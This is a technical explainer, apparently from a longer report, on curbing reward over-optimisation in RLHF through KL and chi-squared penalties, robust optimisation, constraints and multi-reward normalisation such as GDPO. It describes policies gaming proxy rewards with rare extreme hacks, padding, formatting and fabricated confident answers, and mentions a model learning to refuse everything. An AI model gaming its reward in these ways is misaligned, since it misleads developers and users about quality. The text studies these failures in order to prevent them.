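For a single prompt, the usual training objective is the average of r(y) − λ · log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over the policy's answers. To see why the exact solution is the best policy, write it as

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / λ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = λ · log(π\*(y) / π₀(y)) + λ · log Z

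If we put this expression in place of the reward, the π₀ terms cancel and leave

objective = λ · log Z − λ · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the best policy.

The reward and the penalty affect π\* only through the ratio r/λ, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving λ. For example, Wang, Zhang and colleagues divided their proxy's scores by the scores' standard deviation, 2.161, and trained with λ = 0.005. With the raw scores, they would have needed λ = 0.0108 for the same optimum. A value of λ from another paper is therefore useful only if the paper also reports the spread of the scores. The relevant spread is among answers to the same prompt, because adding a constant to all their scores changes only Z.

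GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of answers to the same prompt. If the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, doubling every score therefore has no effect, but the penalty's strength relative to the raw scores varies between prompts. That strength is the penalty coefficient λ times the group's standard deviation, so the penalty is weakest where all the answers score about the same, which is also where the differences are most likely to be noise.

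### Whether the penalty does more than stop training early

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised the proxy reward reached at a given KL but not the gold reward. A developer who compares penalties by proxy reward will therefore see an improvement that is absent from the gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Wang, Du and colleagues seem to report the opposite, since their gold reward fell less under stronger penalties.

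Both findings can hold because Gao and colleagues compared gold reward at equal KL, while Wang, Du and colleagues measured how far gold reward fell from each run's peak. Suppose that every run follows the same curve, gold reward = d(0.3 − 0.1 · log d), and that the penalty only determines where on the curve the run ends.

| Penalty | KL at the end (nats) | Final gold reward | Fall from the run's peak |
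|---|---|---|---|
| None | 225 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Moderate | 81 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Strong | 36 | 0.72 | 0 |

In this invented example, the penalty prevents almost all of the fall in gold reward but never improves gold reward at any given KL. Stopping the unpenalised run at 55 nats would give 0.74, slightly better than either penalised run. A developer can check whether a penalty does more than early stopping by plotting gold reward against KL for several coefficients. If the curves coincide, early stopping achieves the same result with a single run.

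A penalty can still be convenient when the developer can afford only a few gold scores, because a run that settles near its best point is less sensitive to exactly when it stops. Early stopping requires frequent gold scores, but it needs no search over coefficients and saves the computation that the rest of the run would have used.

### Why a short run cannot compare penalties

The KL penalty has almost no effect at the start of training. The divergence is zero at the reference policy and at first grows with the square of the policy's movement, while the reward grows in proportion to the movement. Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe the resulting change in a feature after t steps as

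change = A · (1 − exp(−t / τ))

A is the eventual change and τ is the number of steps needed to complete 63% of it. If training reached the exact optimum, both would be proportional to 1/λ, so the initial rate A/τ would not depend on λ.

They tested this by increasing the reward for headers and list markers and training three policies for 400 steps at each of three penalties. The table shows how much more formatting the policies used than policies trained without the increase.

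| λ | Eventual change (elements per answer) | τ (steps) | Initial change per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 7.4 | 42 | 0.150 |
| 0.005 | 6.0 | 28 | 0.122 |
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 17 | 0.137 |

The initial rate hardly depended on the penalty. In a pilot run of 20 or 30 steps, a weak penalty would therefore look about as safe as a strong one. A penalty also does little to stop the policy from learning a hack in the first few dozen steps.

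Quadrupling λ only about halved the eventual change, when it should have cut it to a quarter. The researchers conjecture that the training algorithm adds a hidden penalty of about 0.0065, perhaps through small update steps or limits on each update. In a follow-up, they estimated this penalty at 0.0029 when they raised the reward for formatting and at zero when they lowered that reward, so a developer can't rely on it. At the weakest λ in the follow-up, 0.00125, every answer from the policies trained to use less formatting eventually reached the 1,024-token limit.

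### When rare, extreme errors defeat the penalty

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked in *Catastrophic Goodhart* whether limiting KL is enough to limit the damage from reward errors. Their answer depends on how often the reward model makes extremely large errors, and so on whether its error distribution is heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and bounded distributions are light-tailed.

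Suppose that a policy copies the reference policy except that, with probability α = 10/t, it gives an answer the reward model overrates by at least t points. This adds about 10 points or more to the average proxy reward, whatever t is. If the reference policy gives such answers with probability q, the cost is

KL = α · log(α / q) + (1 − α) · log[(1 − α) / (1 − q)]

The table compares a heavy tail, where q = 1/t², with a light one, where q = exp(−t).

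| Size of error t | Share of answers with the error | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can gain 10 points with almost no KL divergence. At t = 10,000, the whole gain comes from one answer in a thousand, and the rest are no better than before. With the light tail, the KL divergence stays near 10 nats, and any method of gaining 10 points requires at least 7.6 nats.

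Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If true quality is light-tailed, these policies are hardly better than the reference policy. When the reward is light-tailed, limiting KL also limits the gain in average reward, which shrinks to zero as KL does.

A bound from Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, helps explain the difference. For any s > 0,

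average error under π ≤ [KL(π ‖ π₀) + log E₀(exp(s · error))] / s

where error means the absolute difference between proxy and true reward, and E₀ is the average over the reference policy's answers. With light tails, some s makes the second term finite, so a KL limit also limits the average error. With heavy tails, the term is infinite for every s and the bound says nothing.

A limited average error doesn't guarantee better answers. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality is light-tailed but unbounded. They think real errors probably violate independence. In Gans's three-answer example, errors are bounded, but the policy became worse than the reference because the worst answer had the largest error.

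Heavy tails also don't make failure certain. The theorem shows only that bad policies with low KL exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL are more likely to both grow, which might still improve quality. They are more pessimistic about the common practice of adjusting λ to hold KL near a target. Once the average reward is large, a policy held near a fixed KL may gain more reward by making rare hacks more extreme than by keeping its ordinary answers good.

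Bounding each answer's score, as a sigmoid does, removes heavy tails, but bounding only the average reward does not, because the policy can still reach that average through rare answers with extreme scores.

The available tests suggest that real reward models have light tails. Kwa and colleagues sampled 16,000 texts from Llama 2 7B-chat, scored them with the Starling 7B-alpha reward model, and found that the scores were roughly normally distributed. A smaller reward model gave a similar result on 30,000 sequences of random tokens, but Starling's scores on such sequences were ambiguous. The researchers also searched directly for token sequences with high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence in 1% of its answers would have moved 13.35 nats from the reference and gained only 0.026 in average reward.

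The two reward models were fairly small, and 16,000 samples would probably miss an error that occurs once in a million answers. The researchers also measured the tails of the reward, which usually but not always reflect the tails of the error.

### Chi-squared penalties

KL undercharges for rare answers because it depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio. The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself:

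χ²(π ‖ π₀) = E[π(y) / π₀(y)] − 1

where the average is over the new policy's answers. Raising an answer's probability from 50% to 70% costs 0.082 nats of KL, and so does raising another's from one in a million to 1%. The chi-squared costs are 0.16 and about 100.

Laidlaw and colleagues, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), use this divergence to guarantee an improvement in true reward. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, and measure both gains in standard deviations. The part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with true reward has a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²), and no policy can raise the average of any quantity by more than its standard deviation times √χ². For positive ρ, it follows that

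gain in true reward ≥ [gain in proxy reward − √(1 − ρ²) · √χ²] / ρ

In Gans's example, ρ is about 0.88. The last two columns compare the guaranteed average quality with the actual average quality, which was 0.743 before training.

| λ | KL | χ² | Quality guaranteed | Quality reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.035 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.830 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 2.9 | 0.782 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 2.3 | 23 | 0.542 | 0.555 |

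As the trained policy comes to give mostly the bad answer, KL rises about fourfold and χ² about 25-fold. The guarantee falls as the policy's actual quality falls, even though it can be calculated without measuring that quality.

A developer can train on this bound by subtracting σ√(1 − ρ²) · √χ² from the proxy reward, where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy scores under the reference policy. As *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* notes, this penalises movement away from the reference policy more when the correlation ρ is weak. The penalty also scales with the reward, since doubling the scores doubles σ. The developer has to estimate ρ from gold scores on the reference policy's answers. If the sample misses a rare, badly overrated answer, the estimate will be too high and the guarantee may fail.

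*Correlated Proxies* applies the penalty to the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each situation and takes each action there. This gave higher true reward than penalising only changes in action probabilities in all the reward-hacking benchmarks tested. The chi-squared version often beat KL and was less sensitive to the choice of coefficient. For a language model that writes a single reply, the whole reply can count as one action, and the occupancy measure is then the distribution over replies.

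### Direct preference optimisation

DPO can over-optimise even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports consistent over-optimisation in DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, for models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and at different KL budgets.

DPO compares only the answers within each labelled pair. Suppose both answers start with a probability of 1%. Training can fit the label by lowering the preferred answer to 0.5% and the rejected one to 0.01%. The preferred answer is then 50 times as likely as the rejected one, but about 1.5% of the total probability has moved to other answers, which may never have appeared in a comparison. Early stopping therefore matters here too. DPO training doesn't normally generate answers, so the developer has to sample and score them from each checkpoint.

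Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty built into DPO is too weak and combine it with a chi-squared penalty. If z is the ratio π(y)/π₀(y), the two methods treat these quantities as an answer's reward:

DPO: λ · log z

with half the chi-squared divergence added to KL: λ · (z + log z)

The combined penalty requires changing one line of the training code. If one answer's reward is 10λ higher than that of an answer whose probability stays the same, DPO multiplies the higher-reward answer's probability by about 22,000, while the combined penalty multiplies it by about 9. An error in the comparisons can therefore change the policy much less than it could under DPO.

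The guarantee concerns how much preference data the method needs. Huang, Zhan and colleagues define a policy's coverage as the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over its answers, which is one plus its chi-squared divergence from π₀. Their method can compete with any policy that the data cover well, and it never does much worse than the reference policy. Ordinary methods may need data that cover every policy training could produce. Adding an imitation term to DPO is another common fix, but they prove that it doesn't give the same guarantee without assumptions that language models don't meet.

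The proof assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the researchers show that no method can achieve the same guarantee for arbitrary preferences. The proof also treats the annotators' preferences as the true reward. If annotators like padding, the method guards against errors in estimating that preference, but the policy can still learn to pad.

### Allowing for errors in the scores

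A developer can also train the policy to perform well under the worst plausible error in the reward model's scores. Standard robust optimisation maximises the average reward after an imagined adversary has changed the scores of a prompt's answers by a total of up to δ points. The adversary reduces the average most by lowering the score of the most likely answer, so the objective strongly favours policies that spread their probability evenly across answers.

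Wang, Liu and Blanchet minimise regret instead, which is the gap between the policy's average reward and the best that any policy could have earned under the same altered scores. If answer i has score rᵢ and probability πᵢ, the worst-case regret is

δ + (largest value of rᵢ − δπᵢ) − (average score under the policy)

For three answers with scores 3, 2 and 1, and δ = 4, standard robust optimisation gives each answer a third of the probability, whatever its score. Minimising regret gives them 58%, 33% and 8%. The best answer stays the most likely, but the others keep some probability in case the reward model has underrated one of them.

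In training, the method gives sampled answers a bonus based on their scores and probabilities. The version that performed best also raises δ as the policy moves away from the reference, because reward errors usually grow with that distance. The researchers trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy against a small reward model and measured gold reward with a larger one, averaging five runs per method.

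| Method | Highest gold reward | KL at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Minimising regret | 1.43 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 27 |
| Ensemble with disagreement penalty | 1.00 | 36 |
| Standard robust optimisation | 0.79 | 33 |

Training that assumed the worst about every answer performed less well than ordinary training, at least when the developer stopped each run at its peak. Minimising regret gave a promising but modest gain. The researchers used a stronger reward model to choose the method's settings, and the proxy and gold models were both versions of DeBERTa, so the two may share errors. Gold reward could still fall after its peak, which means that minimising regret doesn't replace early stopping.

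### Choosing n and softening the selection

Best-of-n is the easiest of the three to tune, because the developer can test every n on one stored pool of answers. The developer should choose n separately for each kind of task, then check the choice on prompts that weren't used to make it. Over-optimisation may never be what limits n. Wang, Du and colleagues saw no fall in gold reward up to 256 draws, so the compute needed to draw answers would probably have set the limit in their case.

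If gold reward does fall, the developer can reduce n or stop always choosing the top answer. A softer rule draws n answers and keeps answer i with probability

exp(rᵢ / λ) / (sum of exp(rⱼ / λ) over all n answers)

A very small λ gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large one gives a random draw. As n grows, the selected answers approach the distribution π\* that solves the KL-penalised objective. With 100 draws in Gans's example, the softer rule with λ = 0.035 raises average quality from 0.47 to about 0.86, because the bad answer's lead of 0.02 hardly changes the odds of selection.

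The developer can also use the stored pool to calculate the expected gold reward for any λ, and so tune the rule without generating new answers. The rule doesn't help against extreme errors, because an answer whose score leads by many times λ is still chosen almost every time. If the reward model occasionally gives wildly high scores, the developer needs to cap them first.

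## Balancing several objectives

Even carefully limited optimisation can degrade qualities that the reward leaves out. Developers therefore often combine rewards for several qualities, such as helpfulness, honesty and brevity, and then have to decide how much of one to give up for another.

### Why omitted qualities decline

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a system whose state has L attributes that people value, while the reward counts only some of them. They make four main assumptions:

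- People always prefer more of every attribute.
- Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another.
- Changing any attribute far enough makes the state either impossible or undesirable.
- Optimisation continues until the proxy reward approaches its maximum.

If the system settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it further and spend the freed resources on something the reward includes. If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, people's welfare will drop below any given level. This holds whichever attributes the reward omits and whatever optimisation method the system uses.

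Their example is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the reward counts only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero. The starting values here are invented.

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
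|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Adding diversity to the reward raises the final value to 17.3, but well-being still falls to zero. In this example, rewarding more measures reduces the damage but does not eliminate it.

The theorem describes unlimited optimisation, and early stopping could end the process near the midpoint. A language model can also improve in several ways at once if its answers start out poor. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy still fits the pattern, because it became more complete but less concise and less accurate.

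### Where weighted sums fail

The usual way to combine rewards is to add them with fixed weights:

total = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) uses the term "misweighting" for a proxy that includes the right qualities but gives them the wrong relative importance. This can happen by accident when the rewards have different scales. If helpfulness scores vary five times as much as honesty scores, equal weights give helpfulness five times the influence. The balance can also shift during training. Once almost every answer earns the maximum for format, that reward no longer distinguishes between answers, and the policy learns mainly from the other rewards. Adding a reward can also weaken the influence of the existing ones, as in the GPT-4o update.

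Even when the rewards have equal scales, a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. The last column of this table uses a different way of adding the scores.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Honesty | Sum | Sum of log-sigmoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful but dishonest | 5 | −1 | 4 | −1.32 |
| Balanced | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | −0.40 |
| Honest but unhelpful | −1 | 5 | 4 | −1.32 |

No choice of weights ranks the balanced answer first. If the weights add up to one, the balanced answer beats the dishonest one only when the weight on helpfulness is below 0.42, and beats the unhelpful one only when that weight is above 0.58.

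### Adding log-sigmoids

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) derives the last column by defining an answer as good on some quality if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), the sigmoid of the answer's reward minus the reference answer's reward.

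The aim is to make each answer more likely in proportion to its chance of being good, or to a power of that chance:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · P(good)^(1/λ)

The exact solution of the usual training objective multiplies π₀(y) by exp(reward/λ). The two match if the reward is the logarithm of P(good):

reward = log σ(r − r_ref)

For several qualities, the chance that an answer is good on all of them is the product of the separate chances, provided that the judgements are independent. The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

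total = log σ(r₁ − r₁,ref) + … + log σ(rₙ − rₙ,ref)

With both references at zero, the dishonest answer has a 99% chance of being good on helpfulness and a 27% chance on honesty, which gives a 27% chance of being good on both. The balanced answer has an 82% chance on each and a 67% chance on both. Each term is the logarithm of one of these probabilities and has a maximum of zero, so a very high score adds almost nothing, while a very low one can subtract any amount. Unlike the sigmoid itself, which is flat at both ends, its logarithm stays steep at low scores, so the policy always gains by improving its worst quality.

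Independence is a strong assumption. For example, a rater who misses a false claim may judge an answer both honest and helpful. The developer also has to choose the references, which set the balance between objectives as weights would. A lower reference for helpfulness is easier to exceed, so training shifts towards honesty sooner.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's preference data for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model against two 220-million-parameter reward models. An answer counted as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the starting policy's median on both qualities. The log-sigmoid sum won more often than the best of nine weighted sums in best-of-n and in reinforcement learning. Its lead was largest far from the reference policy, where the weighted sum's win rate declined. In tests with one reward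 at a time, the method also reduced needless lists and stock advice to see a professional.

A win requires success on both qualities, which is almost exactly what the log-sigmoid sum rewards, so the definition favours the new method. The larger reward model was also trained on the same preference data as the proxies, so it could share their errors. The reference answer matters too, because in a test on helpfulness alone, taking the log-sigmoid of the raw score without one gave worse results than ordinary training.

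### Setting a floor or a ceiling

Developers often know what level of a quality they need, but not how much of another quality it is worth. They can then maximise one reward subject to a constraint on another:

maximise E[r₀] subject to E[r₁] ≥ θ

The standard method combines the two in a function called the Lagrangian:

E[r₀] + μ · (E[r₁] − θ)

The multiplier μ is a weight that training adjusts. The policy trains on r₀ + μr₁, and after each batch the algorithm updates

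μ ← max(0, μ + η · (θ − E[r₁]))

where η is a step size. If the floor is 0.9, the current average is 0.7 and η is 0.1, μ rises by 0.02. It keeps rising until the policy meets the floor, then falls if the policy exceeds it. For a ceiling, the signs reverse. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives an early argument for constraints: a large enough reward elsewhere can compensate for a fixed penalty, so blocking an action can work better than penalising it.

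A constraint on an average still allows bad individual answers. A policy that gives the dishonest and the unhelpful answer equally often averages 2 on both qualities, so it would meet a minimum average honesty score of 1.5 even though half its answers score −1. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) instead counts each violation as 1 and limits how often violations occur. Allowing at most 1% of answers to score below 1 on honesty would rule out this policy.

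Using the final value of μ as a fixed weight can fail if the constraint requires a mixture of two answers, because the policy will either always choose one of them or have no preference between them. *ReLOAD* (2023) calls this use of a fixed weight the "scalarization fallacy". *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no weighted sum produces the desired policy. Although the developer still has to find the right μ, a KL penalty largely solves this problem in theory, because each value of μ then has a single best policy, which can mix answers.

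Constraints can also fail in training. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent in a simulated arena was given an impossible constraint, never touching the ground. The constraint's multiplier grew until performance collapsed. Rescaling the multipliers to add up to a fixed total prevents this growth. In another test, the agent met every constraint but failed completely at its main task until the researchers made success a constraint as well. A language model whose only constraint is a minimum level of honesty could similarly learn to refuse every request.

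### Stopping each reward where it becomes misleading

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used constraints to counter over-optimisation. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other whether its intent matched, for example whether both were questions. The gold reward was an average of other automatic measures of text quality and diversity.

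"Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF" reports that when a model was trained on either of two proxy rewards alone, the gold reward, a stand-in for true quality, rose and then fell. The paper calls the value of the proxy reward at that peak the proxy point. When the gold reward was fitted as a function of both proxy rewards, its highest point was not at the two separate proxy points. The proxy rewards were correlated, so the safe level of one depended on the level of the other. A developer who measures each limit separately may therefore set both in the wrong place.

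Their constrained methods adjust the weights during training so that each reward reaches its proxy point but does not exceed it. They report better gold scores with these methods. One version searches for the proxy points within a single run, so it needs no preliminary runs. Both versions need gold scores, and no people rated the results.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later applied the idea to a learned reward model. The researchers trained several policies without a KL penalty and used the most conservative of the resulting proxy points. KL divergence replaced the main reward, so the policy had to reach the chosen score while staying close to the reference policy.

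Girgis and colleagues extended constraints to GRPO and tested them on a simple grid game, a driving benchmark and mathematical reasoning. They report better adherence to the constraints in all three, with task performance at least as good as before. They also cite Dai and colleagues, who maximise helpfulness subject to limits on harm. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) combines fixed weights for qualities that the developer is willing to trade off with multipliers for those that have a required level.

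### Normalising each reward separately

Weighted sums have another problem when used with GRPO. The usual practice is to add the rewards and then standardise the total within each group of answers. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this discards information. If there are two rewards, each either 0 or 1, and two answers per group, the totals might be 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. All three pairs give advantages of −1 and +1, although one answer beats the other on both rewards only when the totals are 0 and 2.

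Their method, GDPO, standardises each reward first and then adds the results:

advantage = w₁ · (r₁ − mean of r₁) / (SD of r₁) + … + wₙ · (rₙ − mean of rₙ) / (SD of rₙ)

Standardising across the whole batch as a last step keeps the advantages from growing with the number of rewards. This invented group of four answers shows the difference before that step.

| Answer | Correct | Right format | Add first | Standardise first |
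|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| B | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| C | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

Adding the scores before standardising them gives the only correct answer the same credit as each of two wrong answers with good formatting. Standardising each score first gives the correct answer more credit, because correctness is rarer than good formatting in this group.

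Even when two equally weighted rewards are normalised separately, their standardised scores cancel if the rewards are exact opposites within a group. Liu and colleagues give such a group as a case where GDPO keeps a signal, but the signal disappears once the scores are added. Separate normalisation also magnifies rare differences. If one answer in sixteen fails a format check, it gets a format advantage of −3.9, which is too large a penalty if the check is unreliable.

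The same issue affects constraints. Girgis and colleagues show that when GRPO standardises the total, the effective weight of each part is

weight × (SD of that part) / (SD of the total)

Suppose the main reward has a standard deviation (SD) of 1 and a constraint has an SD of 0.2. If the two are uncorrelated and each has a weight of 0.5, their effective weights are 0.98 and 0.20. Raising one multiplier also changes the SD of the total, and so the effective weight of every other part. Girgis and colleagues standardise the parts first, which made training more stable in their grid game.

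Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, average accuracy over five runs was 32.8% with GDPO, compared with 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of outputs in the correct format was 80.7%, compared with 76.3%. When they only removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, the model never learned the correct format and scored 0% on it.

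The results in the paper's tables are more mixed than its claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO. GRPO was slightly more accurate in several of the maths comparisons that used the larger models. With three coding rewards, models trained with either method passed about the same share of tests, but those trained with GDPO produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong answers. Other researchers have since used GDPO to train a search agent, in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), and models that improve prompts for image generators, in *APE* (2026).

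### Conditional rewards

Even with separate normalisation, a policy can still learn the easiest reward first. Liu and colleagues rewarded maths answers for being correct and for staying under 4,000 tokens. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy reached almost the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped. For the 7-billion-parameter policy, reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a difficult maths competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

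If correctness and brevity have equal weight, a short wrong answer earns as much as a long correct one. A conditional reward avoids this by giving the point for brevity only if the answer is correct. The same approach works for any pair of rewards with a clear order of importance. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, in per cent.

| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME answers over limit | MATH accuracy | MATH answers over limit |
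|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4 | 85.6 | 93.6 | 26.0 |
| GRPO, separate length reward | 50.2 | 2.1 | 94.1 | 0.5 |
| GDPO, separate length reward | 53.1 | 0.2 | 93.9 | 0.1 |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3 | 29.2 | 93.2 | 2.7 |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7 | 12.3 | 93.9 | 1.4 |

On AIME, only GDPO with the conditional reward beat the original model's accuracy, though it produced more overlong answers than GDPO with the separate reward. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a lead of 2.3 points could be chance. The clearer benefit is that adjusting the weights worked again, since lowering the weight on length now steadily increased the share of overlong answers.

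One drawback of giving the length reward only to correct answers is that an answer that wrongly passes the correctness check earns both rewards. The condition also weakens the length reward on hard problems. If the policy is right 5% of the time, 44% of groups of sixteen answers contain no correct answer and so provide no training signal about length.

### Training in stages and merging models

A developer can also change the reward over time instead of combining all the objectives at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can work in their model if the reward at each stage counts the attributes that add the most value per unit of resource. In the recommender example, the reward should first count revenue and engagement, and the developer should stop optimising or change the reward when all four attributes reach 5. The guarantee requires short stages and a system that never wastes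 resources. If the system can also hold the uncounted attributes fixed, repeatedly trading the least valuable attribute for the most valuable one leads to the best possible state.

This result is theoretical, and it requires the developer to know at every stage how much each attribute matters, including attributes the reward leaves out. A new stage also may not undo the side effects of the previous one, such as the extra formatting that public models kept after preference training.

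Model merging trains a separate copy of the policy on each reward and then averages their parameters:

merged parameters = a · (parameters of model 1) + (1 − a) · (parameters of model 2)

*Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) cites a well-known version of merging, "rewarded soups", by Ramé and colleagues (2023). The main attraction of merging is that it requires less training. Comparing nine balances between two rewards takes nine training runs with a weighted sum but only two with merging, because the developer can change the balance, a, after training. Each merged model still needs its own evaluation, since averaging parameters does not simply average behaviour. Both copies may also be over-optimised before the developer merges them, because each trains on one reward with nothing to restrain it.

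Of the three methods, a conditional reward is the best-supported choice when one quality clearly comes first and can be tested reliably. Merging suits a developer who has to offer many different balances, and training in stages suits a developer who can measure quality broadly between stages.

### Choosing the weights

Before comparing weights, the developer should put the rewards on one scale by dividing each by its standard deviation among answers to the same prompt. The total should also be rescaled, because adding four uncorrelated rewards, each with a standard deviation of 1, gives a total with a standard deviation of 2, which has the same effect as halving λ. Otherwise, a change that seems to come from the new balance of rewards may come from stronger optimisation.

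The developer then trains one policy for each of several weightings and plots the gold measures of the two qualities against each other. These results are invented.

| Weight on honesty | Helpfulness win rate | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 55% |
| 0.25 | 61% | 66% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 72% |
| 0.75 | 49% | 73% |
| 1 | 40% | 71% |

The last row is worse than the one above it on both measures, so the developer can discard it. Raising the weight from 0.25 to 0.5 adds 6 points of accuracy and loses 3 points of helpfulness, while raising it further to 0.75 adds 1 point of accuracy and loses 9 of helpfulness. A weight near 0.5 looks sensible unless errors are very serious. The plot shows the trade-off at each weight, but someone still has to decide how much accuracy matters relative to helpfulness in the application. The plot should also include the share of answers that pass on both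 measures, because both averages can be good even when each answer fails on one measure.

For every policy on the plot, the developer should also record features of its answers that training did not target, to catch side effects such as the overconfidence that followed a length penalty. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a developer who corrects several biases at once must still check the trained policy's own answers.

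Changing one reward can upset the balance between objectives, even if the weights stay the same. Retraining a reward model may alter the spread of its scores, and a new penalty may change how two qualities vary together. After each change, the developer can rescale the rewards and train three policies, one at the current weights and one on either side of them.

### When every reward has the same blind spot

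All of these methods need at least one reward that scores the flawed answer lower. Suppose a fabricated answer scores higher than an honest one on helpfulness, clarity and apparent accuracy, because all three judges give higher scores to confident, specific answers. The fabricated answer then has the higher total under any positive weights and under a sum of log-sigmoids. Normalising each reward separately preserves the order of its scores, so the fabricated answer still ranks first. A floor on apparent accuracy also favours the fabricated answer, which meets it more easily.

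Using many rewards can therefore seem safer than it is. Wang, Tian and colleagues warn that AI judges pass on their blind spots and biases, and that updating evaluators and policies together can stabilise shared blind spots instead of removing them. Three scores from the same judge model may contain little more information than a single score.

Before adjusting any reward weights, a developer can test whether doing so is likely to help. The developer collects pairs of answers, preferably from a late checkpoint, in which people or a source-based check have found one answer clearly worse, then counts how many rewards also score that answer lower. If at least one reward does, changing its weight or setting a floor on it may help. If none does, the developer needs a new source of information, such as a judge that can read the cited documents or an expert in the subject.
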